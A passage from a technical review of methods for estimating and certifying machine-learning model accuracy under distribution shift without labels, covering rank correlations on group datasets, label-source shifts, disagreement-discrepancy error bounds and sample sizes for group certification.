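| Satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Tissue slides | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds over land | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
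| CheXpert, women who are ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.78 |

Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, but on none of the three group datasets. Different methods worked on Waterbirds and CheXpert, and a user without labels could not have known which to pick. Difference of confidences, the best method on Waterbirds, ranked the CheXpert models in almost reverse order. One likely reason for the failures on groups is that models can be confident when they are wrong. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be very sure that a blond man is not blond.

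The group results come from 30 models per dataset, made from two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. With so few distinct models, the exact correlations may not hold for other collections, but the contrast with the corruption datasets is large.

### Estimating one model's accuracy

A method can rank models correctly but estimate their accuracy poorly, for example by overestimating every model's accuracy by 20 points. Small average errors don't guarantee a correct ranking either, because models with similar accuracy can still be put in the wrong order. On the tissue slides, ALine-D had the smallest average error of the six methods that Baek and colleagues compared, but agreement had a negative rank correlation with accuracy in *ODP-Bench*. These results are compatible because the two studies used different models.

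Estimating accuracy without labels requires some assumption about the labels, as well as evidence of how large the estimation method's errors are on similar shifts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied a shift in the link between labels and data sources. For example, a classifier trained on clinical notes from two hospitals might use one hospital's local abbreviation to predict a diagnosis that is more common there. In their training data, about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and their main OOD test set reversed these shares.

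On three text datasets, ID and OOD worst-group accuracy were not strongly correlated. This can happen when the share of positive texts changes. Suppose two models classify texts from one source. The first is right on 60% of positives and 95% of negatives, and the second on 70% and 92.5%. Both have 88% accuracy when a fifth of the texts are positive. When four fifths are positive, the first scores 67% and the second 74.5%.

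The evidence against a linear trend is weak because each dataset had only five runs, which differed only in random seed. As with the supernet models, a narrow range of ID accuracy could hide a trend.

The strength of the link was a much better predictor. Tan and colleagues measure it as α, the positive rate in one source divided by the rate in the other. When they varied α across test sets, log α predicted worst-group accuracy with an R² of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets. They recommend running such a stress test before deployment, then monitoring α to estimate accuracy. Computing α requires the positive rate in each source, so the method is not entirely label-free, but a hospital might know those rates from its records without labelling every note.

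### Certifying performance on a group

A certificate has to hold for the particular model and group it covers, so a small average error over past shifts is not enough. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, measured how often estimators avoided overestimating accuracy. Excluding models with domain-adversarial training, which makes features from the two distributions hard to tell apart, ATC did so in only 30% of cases and average confidence in 12%.

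Their alternative trains a second classifier, the critic, on the first model's features or output scores. The critic tries to agree with the model on ID data and disagree with it on unlabelled OOD data. The bound is

OOD error ≤ ID error + (OOD disagreement − ID disagreement) + sampling term

Suppose a model has 8% ID error, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of ID examples and 30% of OOD examples. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD examples and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the sampling term is about 3 points. The upper bound on OOD error is then about 36%, so OOD accuracy is at least about 64%.

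The bound assumes that the true labels do not create a larger gap than the critic found. When it used the model's output scores, the bound held in 99% of cases without domain-adversarial training and 75% of cases with it. It was less precise than ATC's estimates, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with about 7 for ATC.

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that with more than two classes, the original training loss can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data, which may make the bound too optimistic. In almost 80% of 130 comparisons, their corrected loss produced a gap that matched or exceeded the largest one found, but the bounds still failed more often than permitted when the permitted failure rate was small.

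Neither study tested the bound on Waterbirds, CelebA or other spurious-correlation datasets, where shortcuts could break the bound's assumption. If a model's features describe the background well and the bird poorly, a simple critic built on them may be unable to reproduce the true labels on the minority group. The bound could then fail to account for most of the errors there.

Even with more unlabelled data, guarantees require an assumption that links the training and test distributions, such as an unchanged relation between inputs and labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs two possible worlds with the same unlabelled test data but different labels, so any method without labels must behave the same way in both. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a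 standard term in error bounds, which measures whether one classifier can fit both the training and the test labels, cannot in general be estimated without test labels.

Testing the model on a random sample of labelled examples from the group avoids these assumptions. If the model makes no errors on a sample of 59, its accuracy on the group is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If it makes some errors, the same claim requires a larger sample. For a rare group, finding the examples may take more work than labelling them. If the group makes up 2% of incoming data, collecting 59 members means checking about 3,000 examples for group membership.
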